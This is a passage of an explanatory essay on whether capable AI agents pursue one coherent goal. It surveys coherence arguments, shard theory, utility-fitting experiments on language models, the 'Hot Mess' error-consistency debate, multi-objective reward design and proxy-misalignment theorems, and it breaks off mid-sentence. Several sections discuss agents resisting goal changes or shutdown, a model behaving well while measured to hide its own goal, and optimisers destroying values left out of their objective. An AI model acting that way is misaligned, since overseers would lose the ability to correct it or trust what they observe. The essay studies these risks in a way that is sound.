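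Even if they do disappear, the members' separate values can survive. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the committee has a utility function, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Equal weights give the sums in the table, which rank the toppings in the same order as the completed contract. But coherence alone does not determine the weights. A weight of 1 for John and 0 for David would also satisfy the theorem, and David's tastes would then have no influence on the committee's choices.

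### Shard theory

Shard theory starts from how training works, without assuming that an agent has a utility function. Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set it out in 2022 in *The shard theory of human values*. They argue that reward strengthens whatever processes in the brain or network led to it, and does not necessarily make the agent care about reward itself. A baby that drinks juice and finds it rewarding becomes more likely to reach for juice in similar situations. Many such episodes build up a "shard", a drive that influences decisions in some contexts but not others. A trained agent would have many shards, perhaps one for finishing tasks and another for pleasing the user, and its behaviour would depend on which ones the situation activated.

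A small experiment is consistent with this view. In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They also found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by altering them. For the purpose of predicting its moves, the network had more than one goal. But it could not reflect on its goals, so the experiment does not show whether it would have kept them if it could.

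There are reasons to expect an agent's drives to merge once it can think about them. Conflicting drives waste effort, and a compromise could serve all of them better, as in the pizza contract. Also, if an agent can change itself, the drives active while it plans the changes will shape the result, so a drive that appears only in rare situations may lose its influence.

Other considerations suggest that the drives will stay separate. Drives active in different situations seldom conflict, so merging them would gain the agent little. An agent that values both honesty and friendship will judge any plan to change itself by both values, and will tend to reject a plan that removes either. Many people reflect on their values for decades and still care about a wide range of things, though they cannot rewrite their own brains the way an AI system might rewrite itself.

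Shard theory and the coherence argument are less opposed than they seem, because an agent's drives might merge into one utility function that still gives weight to each of them. The two differ more on how an agent gets its values, and how stable its trade-offs are, than on how many values it ends up with.

### The timing problem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single time. An agent could satisfy them with one goal on Monday and another on Tuesday. To rule this out, we need a further reason for an agent to keep its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that an agent has such a reason because keeping its goal makes it more likely to achieve that goal.

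Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to have one goal. They rely on instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she did not fail at her goal then, and by Tuesday she no longer had it. They argue that she never failed to take a means required by a goal she had at the time.

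A critic replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows she will not get one. The critic concludes that she is irrational at that moment, because keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it.

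Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that throwing away something one will need later, such as the paint, is normally irrational. They make an exception for throwing away the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the goal has gone. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is irrational no matter when the failure occurs. If it is irrational for Marian to throw away the paint on the first day, it is hard to see why throwing away her interest in painting should be different.

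Much depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the future. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day and can switch tonight to making ten cakes a day. Over two days, keeping its goal yields 20 paperclips and switching yields ten. A machine that judges both days by its present goal will refuse to switch. In symbols, it maximises

E[Σ V_0(s_t)]

where V_0 is its present way of valuing states and s_t is the state on day t. A machine that instead judges each day by the goal it will have on that day maximises E[Σ V_t(s_t)]. It has no reason to prefer paperclips tomorrow, and would gain most by giving itself a goal that is very easy to achieve. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already shown in an earlier paper that agents resist changes to their goals if they use their present goals to evaluate the future.

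This formal model favours the critics if, as most AI researchers assume, having a goal means wanting the world to turn out a certain way. Gallow's finding that agents with random desires tend to preserve them also depends on agents judging the future by their present desires. Southan defines a goal as an end an agent intends to bring about, and thinks the real disagreement is over what having a goal involves.

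Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and he does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. He also allows that an AI system might protect its goals for other reasons, for example because training gave it values that it cares about keeping.

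## Do more capable models behave more like pursuers of one goal?

If training pushes capable agents toward coherence, more capable language models should have more consistent preferences than weaker ones. Two kinds of test seem to give conflicting results. When researchers asked models to choose between outcomes, the choices of more capable models fitted a single utility function better. But on tasks with known answers, more capable models did not reliably make more consistent mistakes.

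### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. For each pair, a model had to choose the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair ten times in each order because the order can affect the answer.

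A fixed utility for each outcome cannot represent a model that picks the kayak in 14 trials out of 20. The researchers therefore used a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

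The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs. The researchers fitted the utilities to about 9,000 of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close, and then tested whether the utilities predicted the model's usual choice in other pairs. For GPT-4o, the predictions were correct 92% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. Across the models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

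More capable models were also more coherent in other ways. Circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triads in the largest models. The utility a model gave to a lottery moved closer to the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. In a large open model, simple classifiers could predict the fitted utilities from internal activity almost as well as the fit itself predicted choices, but in the smallest model they did little better than chance.

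More capable models also valued some situations according to their likely outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues refitted these values with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the fit was much worse. This is some evidence that the models had instrumental preferences as well as final ones.

### One ranking of many goods

A single utility function can still cover many different goods. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, they became more decisive across the whole range of goods. An agent with one final goal could in principle rank things as different as kayaks and poverty by their usefulness to that goal, but Mazeika and colleagues describe no such goal.

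The shape of the fitted utilities also counts against single-mindedness. When the researchers varied the amount N of a good, such as lives saved in a given country, a logarithmic curve usually fitted well:

U(N) = a ln N + b

This curve is concave. If such utilities can be added together, an agent should divide a fixed budget among equally priced goods in proportion to their values of a, instead of spending it all on one.

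One result does resemble the predicted tendency to protect goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models' ratings of these futures fell more steeply as the original preference got stronger. They caution that this does not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

### How much depends on the wording

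Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and with slightly different questions. They also put the questions after long passages of unrelated software code. The utilities from the different versions of the test correlated strongly.

Larger changes in wording had larger effects. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked models to choose between, for example, 600 people from one group being saved from a terminal illness and 500 from another, without saying what would happen to the group not chosen. A critic reran the experiment and got 6.2 American lives instead of ten. The figure fell to 1.7 when the critic specified that the other group would die. The same change reduced the number of Christian lives that GPT-4o would trade for one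 atheist life from 5.9 to 1.4.

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the sizes of the differences between them changed, and those sizes matter when an agent chooses under uncertainty. The paper's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the answers should differ somewhat. But he agreed that the models do not have a single utility function. For instance, their exchange rates moved much closer to one life for one life when they could reason before answering.

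Results from other kinds of choice are mixed. Buchanan and Foster found that models made highly consistent investment choices, scoring between 0.957 and 1 on an index of transitivity, with OpenAI's leading models at 1. The models did worst on a different condition, which requires that adding a third option not change the choice between the first two.

Moral choices fitted a single ranking less well. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of dilemmas each, varying the stakes and the order of presentation. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 sets, and no model's choices did so in all 12 of its sets.

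*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models six kinds of scenario in which scoring points conflicted with another objective. The strength of the competing objective reliably affected choices in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario. The lack of a reliable effect in the rest could mean that a model's preferences were incoherent, or that it always went for the points, which would be perfectly consistent.

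The inconsistencies do not look like random noise. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, many standard models of noisy choice predict that it will choose x over z at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and data set it examined. These violations alone do not rule out the Thurstonian fit, which can break the rule when outcomes have different variances. But the paper found that several rankings together predicted choices better than a single utility function.

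A model with several rankings would fit shard theory, in which different drives dominate in different situations. The study of moral values supports this less clearly, because it tested whether models drew at random from several consistent rankings, and no model fitted that description in most of its sets.

Models are also inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a user values one flight at $400 and another at $300, and both have the same price, the second would need a $100 discount to be equally attractive. When the researchers asked the models for such discounts directly, the answers persistently disagreed with the models' separate valuations. A system that relies on these estimates could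 make different choices depending on how it asks for them.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A model might rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues looked for a link between ranking and pursuit by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the questions were hypothetical, so the test only compared one stated preference with another.

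*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examined the quality of work by seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The instructions said that if the model's piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

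Other language models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was on offer. Excluding ties, they preferred the piece written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. The writing models could do better, since pieces they wrote when researchers urged them to make an effort won 77% of comparisons. They also responded to some consequences, since offering to fund something harmful made their work worse.

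The models may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or training may have taught them to work equally well whatever the reward. Either would explain the result even if the preferences are real. But an agent that believed the offer and consistently maximised its fitted utility would have worked harder for the outcome it ranked higher. A coherent ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model pursues one goal in everything it does.

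### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues approached the question through errors. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the target, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. For squared errors,

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance/error

Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes, and three courier agents each predict its length many times. An agent that has two predictions makes each one half the time.

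| Predictions | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20 or 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 or 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first agent makes the same mistake every time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might. The second errs on every trip, but its errors average out. The third has both faults.

Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 90 to 4 in a better model and variance falls from 10 to 6, total error falls from 100 to 10, but error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

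Hägele and colleagues studied three leading models of summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (fixing real software problems), along with safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. On the science questions, they also had the three leading models give a probability for each answer, so that a model could express uncertainty instead of guessing.

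### Longer reasoning

Across the tasks, models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is the study's strongest result. Such questions also tend to be harder, but errors were also less consistent in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, and the two were about equally accurate.

Even this comparison does not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. A model might also reason for longer because it is already undecided between answers. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, results usually improved modestly, which also makes a simple causal explanation less likely.

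### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, while variance fell more slowly on the harder questions. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions rose similarly in the Gemma 3 family but not in Llama 3.

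The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper emphasises the exceptions, and that in most experiments larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments, but agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

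A more basic problem concerns the measure itself. *The Hot Mess of AI* mainly uses a version of bias and variance designed for probabilities. An appendix to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that, when each attempt produces a single answer, this version reduces to approximately

error-incoherence = (1 − p_m)/(1 − p_c)

where p_m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and p_c is the share that give the correct one. Suppose a small model is right in four attempts out of ten and gives the same wrong answer in the other six. Its error-incoherence is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A larger model that is right six times and wrong four times scores 0.4/0.4, or 1. The two models are equally inconsistent, but the measure treats all of the larger model's error as variance because its most common answer is correct.

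According to the appendix, this effect alone could produce the reported trend. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But on four alternative measures, the largest model in every family was more consistent than the smallest.

Hägele and colleagues found similar patterns with the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities, but it has a related problem. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, then

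bias² = 2(1 − p)²

variance = 2p(1 − p)

The error is therefore 2(1 − p), and error-incoherence is p, the model's accuracy. So a model that gets better at such a question scores as more incoherent, until it stops making errors.

This seriously weakens the evidence that scale makes errors less consistent on hard questions. The effect of reasoning length is harder to explain away, because models were less accurate on questions that took longer and about equally accurate on long and short attempts at the same question.

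Hägele and colleagues also cite a small survey in which five people ranked 60 AI systems, living things and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. But the coherence raters had to judge, among other things, how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour. A large company with many projects might rank low for coherence even if it managed them all well. The survey therefore doesn't separate having many goals from pursuing them inconsistently.

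### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Benchmarks cannot separate learning a goal from learning to pursue it. Hägele and colleagues therefore built a task with only one goal, finding the lowest point of a function of four variables. The function resembled a long, narrow valley, and a conventional program moved downhill in steps of fixed length. The researchers used 20,000 of the program's runs to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each step from the current position. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to five million parameters.

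Each network then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Small errors can build up over a long run unless something corrects them, so an agent can behave inconsistently even if it has only one goal.

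*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends in simple systems often continue in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. He may be right that the measurements are more reliable, but every training run in this experiment aimed at the same point. The experiment could therefore test how well networks pursue a goal that their training data makes clear, but not which goal they adopt when the data fits more than one.

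### Averaging several attempts

If variance comes from independent differences between attempts, averaging should remove it. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, with E answers in a group,

error = bias² + variance/E

The model above has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 6, so its error-incoherence is 0.6 for single answers, 0.27 for groups of four, and 0.04 for groups of 32. Averaging over larger groups never brings the total error below 4, because it does not correct a mistake that every attempt shares.

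Averaging also helps reconcile the two lines of evidence. Mazeika and colleagues combined 20 answers to each question before testing how well a utility function predicted a model's choices, which removed much of the variation between answers. On average, GPT-4o gave its more common answer to a question 90% of the time. A model can therefore have a stable average ranking and still sometimes give answers that contradict it.

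An agent often cannot average its actions. If the courier agent sends the only copy of a document to the wrong address, 31 better decisions on other occasions will not bring it back. Hägele and colleagues also note that actions in the world are often impossible to reverse, but they expect other forms of error correction to help, such as noticing a mistake and going back.

### Varied behaviour and steady goals

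Measuring bias and variance requires a target, and Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where the right outcome was clear. Developers often cannot specify what they want so precisely. The researchers therefore split bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Greater capability should reduce the first part, along with variance, but it cannot correct the second. The researchers expect a capable model with a badly chosen objective to fail mainly by pursuing that objective consistently.

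Variance is also a poor measure of deliberate variety. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that an excellent player could appear incoherent in games that reward random play, such as rock-paper-scissors. Conversely, a courier agent that always sends a van and keeps a cyclist in reserve would show little variance, because its plan is the same every day and the backup makes its deliveries more consistent.

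Whether using different strategies to reach the same goal counts as variance depends on what researchers measure. When they measure whether programs pass tests, different programs that pass the same tests add no variance. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues had no target answer, so they compared numerical representations of the text. Two answers with the same aim could therefore add to the variance by making different points.

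The measure also compares separate runs, so it cannot show whether a model keeps one goal within a run. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time, though they chose this example for its high variance. If an agent's attitude to shutdown varied like this, it might try to avoid shutdown in only half its runs but pursue that aim steadily in each of those runs. The researchers agree that they measured only one kind of coherence.

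Sohl-Dickstein still sees inconsistency between attempts as the less dangerous kind of failure, because an unintended goal would be less likely to persist over time or across copies of a model. He says a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome its developers did not want. The post's author replies that such a model could behave well while researchers were measuring it, and its remaining mistakes might then look like harmless inconsistency.

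## When an agent has several objectives, does one crowd out the rest?

An agent with several objectives can rarely do as well as possible on all of them at once. Suppose the courier agent has 10 hours of van time to divide between delivering parcels and collecting return packages, and every hour produces one unit of whichever task it is spent on. A division is Pareto optimal if no other division does better on one objective without doing worse on the other, and the set of all such divisions is called the Pareto front. Leaving the van idle is never Pareto optimal, because the agent could have used the time for either objective. But every division that uses all 10 hours is on the front, including those that give all 10 hours to one objective, so the agent needs a further rule to choose between them.

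### Three ways to choose

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If deliveries have a weight of 0.6 and collections 0.4, the agent maximises

0.6x + 0.4y

where x and y are the hours it spends on each. Moving an hour from collections to deliveries always adds 0.2, so the agent spends all 10 hours on deliveries. This is a form of scalarisation, which means combining several objectives into one number to be maximised.

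Scalarisation can also use concave functions, such as square roots:

0.6√x + 0.4√y

Each further hour on an objective now adds less than the one before. The total is highest when x/y = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, which means spending about 6.9 hours on deliveries and 3.1 on collections. The reasoning is the same as for concave utility over a single payoff, except that the agent spreads its effort over things it values instead of over uncertain ways to get one thing.

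Under strict priority, the agent compares options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break ties. Designers can soften this rule by setting a level at which the first objective counts as satisfied.

| Rule | Hours on deliveries | Hours on collections |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of square roots | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 6 | 4 |
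| Strict priority for deliveries | 10 | 0 |
| Strict priority for deliveries, satisfied at 7 | 7 | 3 |

A weighted sum also makes the agent very sensitive to small errors in the weights. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, deliveries still get all 10 hours, but swapping the weights leaves them with none. With square roots, the same swap only reduces deliveries from 5.2 hours to 4.8.

One objective does not always crowd out the other under a weighted sum. It did here because every hour was equally productive. If the easiest deliveries and collections come first, the agent might be able to achieve any combination for which x² + y² = 100, where x and y are now the numbers of deliveries and collections instead of hours. With the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it would then choose about 8.3 deliveries and 5.5 collections.

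Some compromises are Pareto optimal but never score highest under a weighted sum. Suppose an agent has only three plans, which achieve 10 deliveries and no collections, no deliveries and 10 collections, or four of each. If the weight on deliveries is w and the weight on collections is 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the compromise never scores highest. If the agent instead takes the square root of each count before applying equal weights, the compromise scores 2 and the other two plans score about 1.58.

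If only long-run averages matter, the agent could do even better by alternating between the two extreme plans, which gives an average of five deliveries and five collections. But if customers need both services every day, alternating would leave one group with nothing each day.

### Strict priority

A single score cannot always represent strict priority. Suppose deliveries could take any value, not just whole numbers, and every combination of deliveries and collections had a score. For each amount of deliveries, one collection would have to score higher than none, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different amounts of deliveries could not overlap, because any increase in deliveries outranks any number of collections. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible amounts of deliveries than fractions, so no such score can exist. But if both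 amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11x + y gives deliveries strict priority, where x is deliveries and y is collections.

Strict priority is also hard to combine with uncertainty. If safety comes strictly before speed, an agent must prefer a plan with a one-in-two-million chance of an accident to one with a one-in-a-million chance, even if the safer plan takes a week longer. Almost every choice changes the risk slightly, so exact ties are rare and speed hardly ever matters. The agent violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, because no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest extra risk. An agent can avoid this by treating all plans below some level of risk as equally safe.

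Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, published in September 2026, contains such a ranking. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Because a model either obeys such rules or breaks them, many plans satisfy the top priority equally, and the model can choose among them by how well they do the task. A model that instead tried to make human control as certain as possible might never get to the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

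### Whether one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a scalar reward, a single number at each step. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise such a reward. In one of its examples, an agent earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To maximise its reward, the agent might have to understand tides, invent tools and persuade people to help. It would then have one final goal and many instrumental ones. *Reward is enough* accepts that designers may want several things at once, but argues that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

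Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a weighted sum misses some good compromises and that strict priority may be impossible to express as a single number. They add that an agent given only a single number cannot tell which objective it came from. If the courier firm decides that collections now matter more than deliveries, an agent that has tracked the two separately can work out a new plan almost at once, and may already have learned a suitable policy for each possible set of weights, while an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again.

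The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum. Designers can reward an agent at each step for the increase in a concave score:

r_t = U(x_(t+1), y_(t+1)) − U(x_t, y_t)

Here x_t and y_t are the agent's running totals for the two objectives at step t. The rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so an agent that maximises their sum will divide its time 6.9 to 3.1 in the square-root example. The agent must see its running totals, because the value of another delivery depends on how many it has already made. The objection about changing weights is stronger, since it applies to any scalar reward.

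Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, social contact and much else. Even salt intake depends on several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. One region of the brain may compare different goods on a common scale, but the value of each good depends on the animal's condition, so food is worth more when the animal is hungry.

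Changing exchange rates do not rule out a single utility function, since the function can take hunger into account. But the biological evidence shows that a process with one criterion can produce agents with many final goals. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an AI agent trained on a scalar reward might develop its own internal objectives in the same way, but think designing them directly is more practical.

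Vamplew and colleagues also argue from safety. The pebble collector resembles the AI in Bostrom's paperclip example, which acquires ever more resources for a trivial goal. They want designers to include safety and ethics as separate objectives, so that people can see which trade-off an agent made and change it if they disagree. They do not think this would guarantee control over a superhuman system. An agent with separate objectives also has to choose one action at a time, and if it chooses by a weighted sum, one objective can still outweigh all the others.

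### Objectives that the designers leave out

Concave scalarisation protects only the objectives that designers include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what can happen to the others. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. People give a robot a proxy for their real objective, which rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. The robot then maximises the proxy.

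If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This result does not by itself imply a disaster, because an attribute's lowest value may be quite tolerable. The main theorem therefore also requires that, for every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Here this means roughly that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. If this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy drives utility to u or below, for any u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy lacks this guarantee.

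The condition is plausible where each attribute becomes less valuable, or more costly to increase, as there is more of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

(∂U/∂s_i)/(∂C/∂s_i)

The sensitivity of attribute i is roughly how much utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. The condition provably holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, if the attributes contribute separately to U and to C, and if increasing any attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources.

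Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. To see the effect, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system shifts resources evenly:

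| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers benefit at first, when revenue and engagement are scarce, but the system keeps making the same trade after it starts to leave the designers worse off. Its proxy rises throughout, so they can't detect the change from the proxy alone.

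Using square roots in the proxy would not help. The proxy would still rise with revenue and engagement, so the system would still sacrifice everything else to increase them. An agent can therefore balance its own objectives well while eliminating something its designers forgot to include.

Three other assumptions matter more. The proxy must always reward having more of what it includes, so the theorem does not apply to a goal that can be fully satisfied. The omitted attributes must compete for resources with the included ones. If improving community well-being required no resources, the robot would have no reason to reduce it. The robot must also optimise fully, since stopping halfway in the example would have given the best possible result.

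*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though the agent cares about all the attributes that people do. In the van example, suppose the true value of the 10 hours is 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y, but the agent maximises 0.6x + 0.4y. The proxy includes both objectives with the right weights, but the agent spends no time on collections, which makes the true value fall without limit. Such results establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that designers are likely to choose one.

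Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the robot holds all omitted attributes constant, so any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain, but the robot has to know what it must not change. In the second, people regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and reduces omitted attributes only when doing so helps the proxy. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

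Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the proxy includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot leaves the others alone. In the recommendation example, people could first put revenue and well-being in the proxy, which would move them from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. They could then do the same for engagement and diversity. But this requires that people can still change the proxy, and an agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to stop them.

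### Uncertainty about the objective

Designers could also build an agent that is uncertain about what they want. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, Eckersley argued in 2018 that an agent's objective should always include some uncertainty. But uncertainty alone does not make an agent hedge by doing a little for each objective it could have.

Suppose the agent gives probability p_i to each possible reward function R_i. Its expected reward for action a is

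Σ p_i E[R_i(a)] = E[Σ p_i R_i(a)]

The right-hand side is what an agent would maximise if it were certain that its reward was the average of all the possibilities. For example, the courier agent might think there is a 60% chance that only deliveries matter and a 40% chance that only collections do. The average reward is 0.6x + 0.4y, so the agent spends all 10 hours on deliveries and ignores collections, even though it thinks there is a 40% chance that only collections matter.

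The agent would hedge if it were risk-averse. If it took the square root of each possible reward before averaging, it would spend 6.9 hours on one objective and 3.1 on the other. If it cared only about the worst case, it would spend five hours on each.

The agent also behaves differently if it can learn which objective matters. If it spends one of its ten hours finding out, it can put the other nine into the right objective, whereas guessing would give it an expected six useful hours. Finding out would be worthwhile even if it took almost four hours. Once the agent has the answer, though, it again spends all its remaining time on one objective.

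Vamplew and colleagues describe a case where it would be sensible for an AI system to ask a person for guidance. A parrot gets loose in an automated factory run by the system, which has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system tracks its objectives separately, it can recognise that it does not know the right trade-off and ask someone, or shut down safely if nobody answers. If the parrot is flying straight at the production line, the system has no time to do either and has to act on its best guess.

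The average also depends on the units of each reward. Suppose an hour of collecting brings in five packages, and the designers count packages instead of hours. The average reward becomes 0.6x + 2y, and the agent switches entirely to collections, though nobody's preferences have changed. A weighted sum of logarithms does not have this problem, because multiplying an amount by five only adds a constant to its logarithm.

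### One network or one for each need

An agent can also combine its objectives when it chooses an action, without first combining their rewards. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared these arrangements in a simple simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent had four internal levels, comparable to an animal's levels of water or sugar. Each level started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. It fell a little with every step and rose when the agent moved to a place with the matching resource. The agent could see only its immediate surroundings and its own levels. To keep all four levels near their targets, it had to keep moving between resources.

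Both designs used Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward that will follow from each action, called the action's Q-value. The first design was a single network with one combined reward. The second, modular design had four smaller networks, one for each need, and each network received a reward only when the level of its own need moved closer to the target. The agent added up the four networks' Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest total. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and trained for 30,000 steps.

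The modular agent needed much less deliberate exploration. Both agents began by moving at random and gradually relied more on what they had learned, and the researchers varied the length of this period from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with a longer period, while the modular agent did about equally well throughout. With just one step, the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need determines where the agent goes, the networks for the other needs learn about places they would not have led it to. Having several goals would then vary the agent's behaviour without any random moves.

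The modular agent also learned faster. Across 50 runs of each design, it reached stable levels before the single network, which initially overshot its targets. Halfway through these runs, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

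The number of networks may not explain all of this, because the two designs also had different rewards. The modular agent's networks received the reduction in d² for their own need, where d is the distance from the target. The single network received the reduction in

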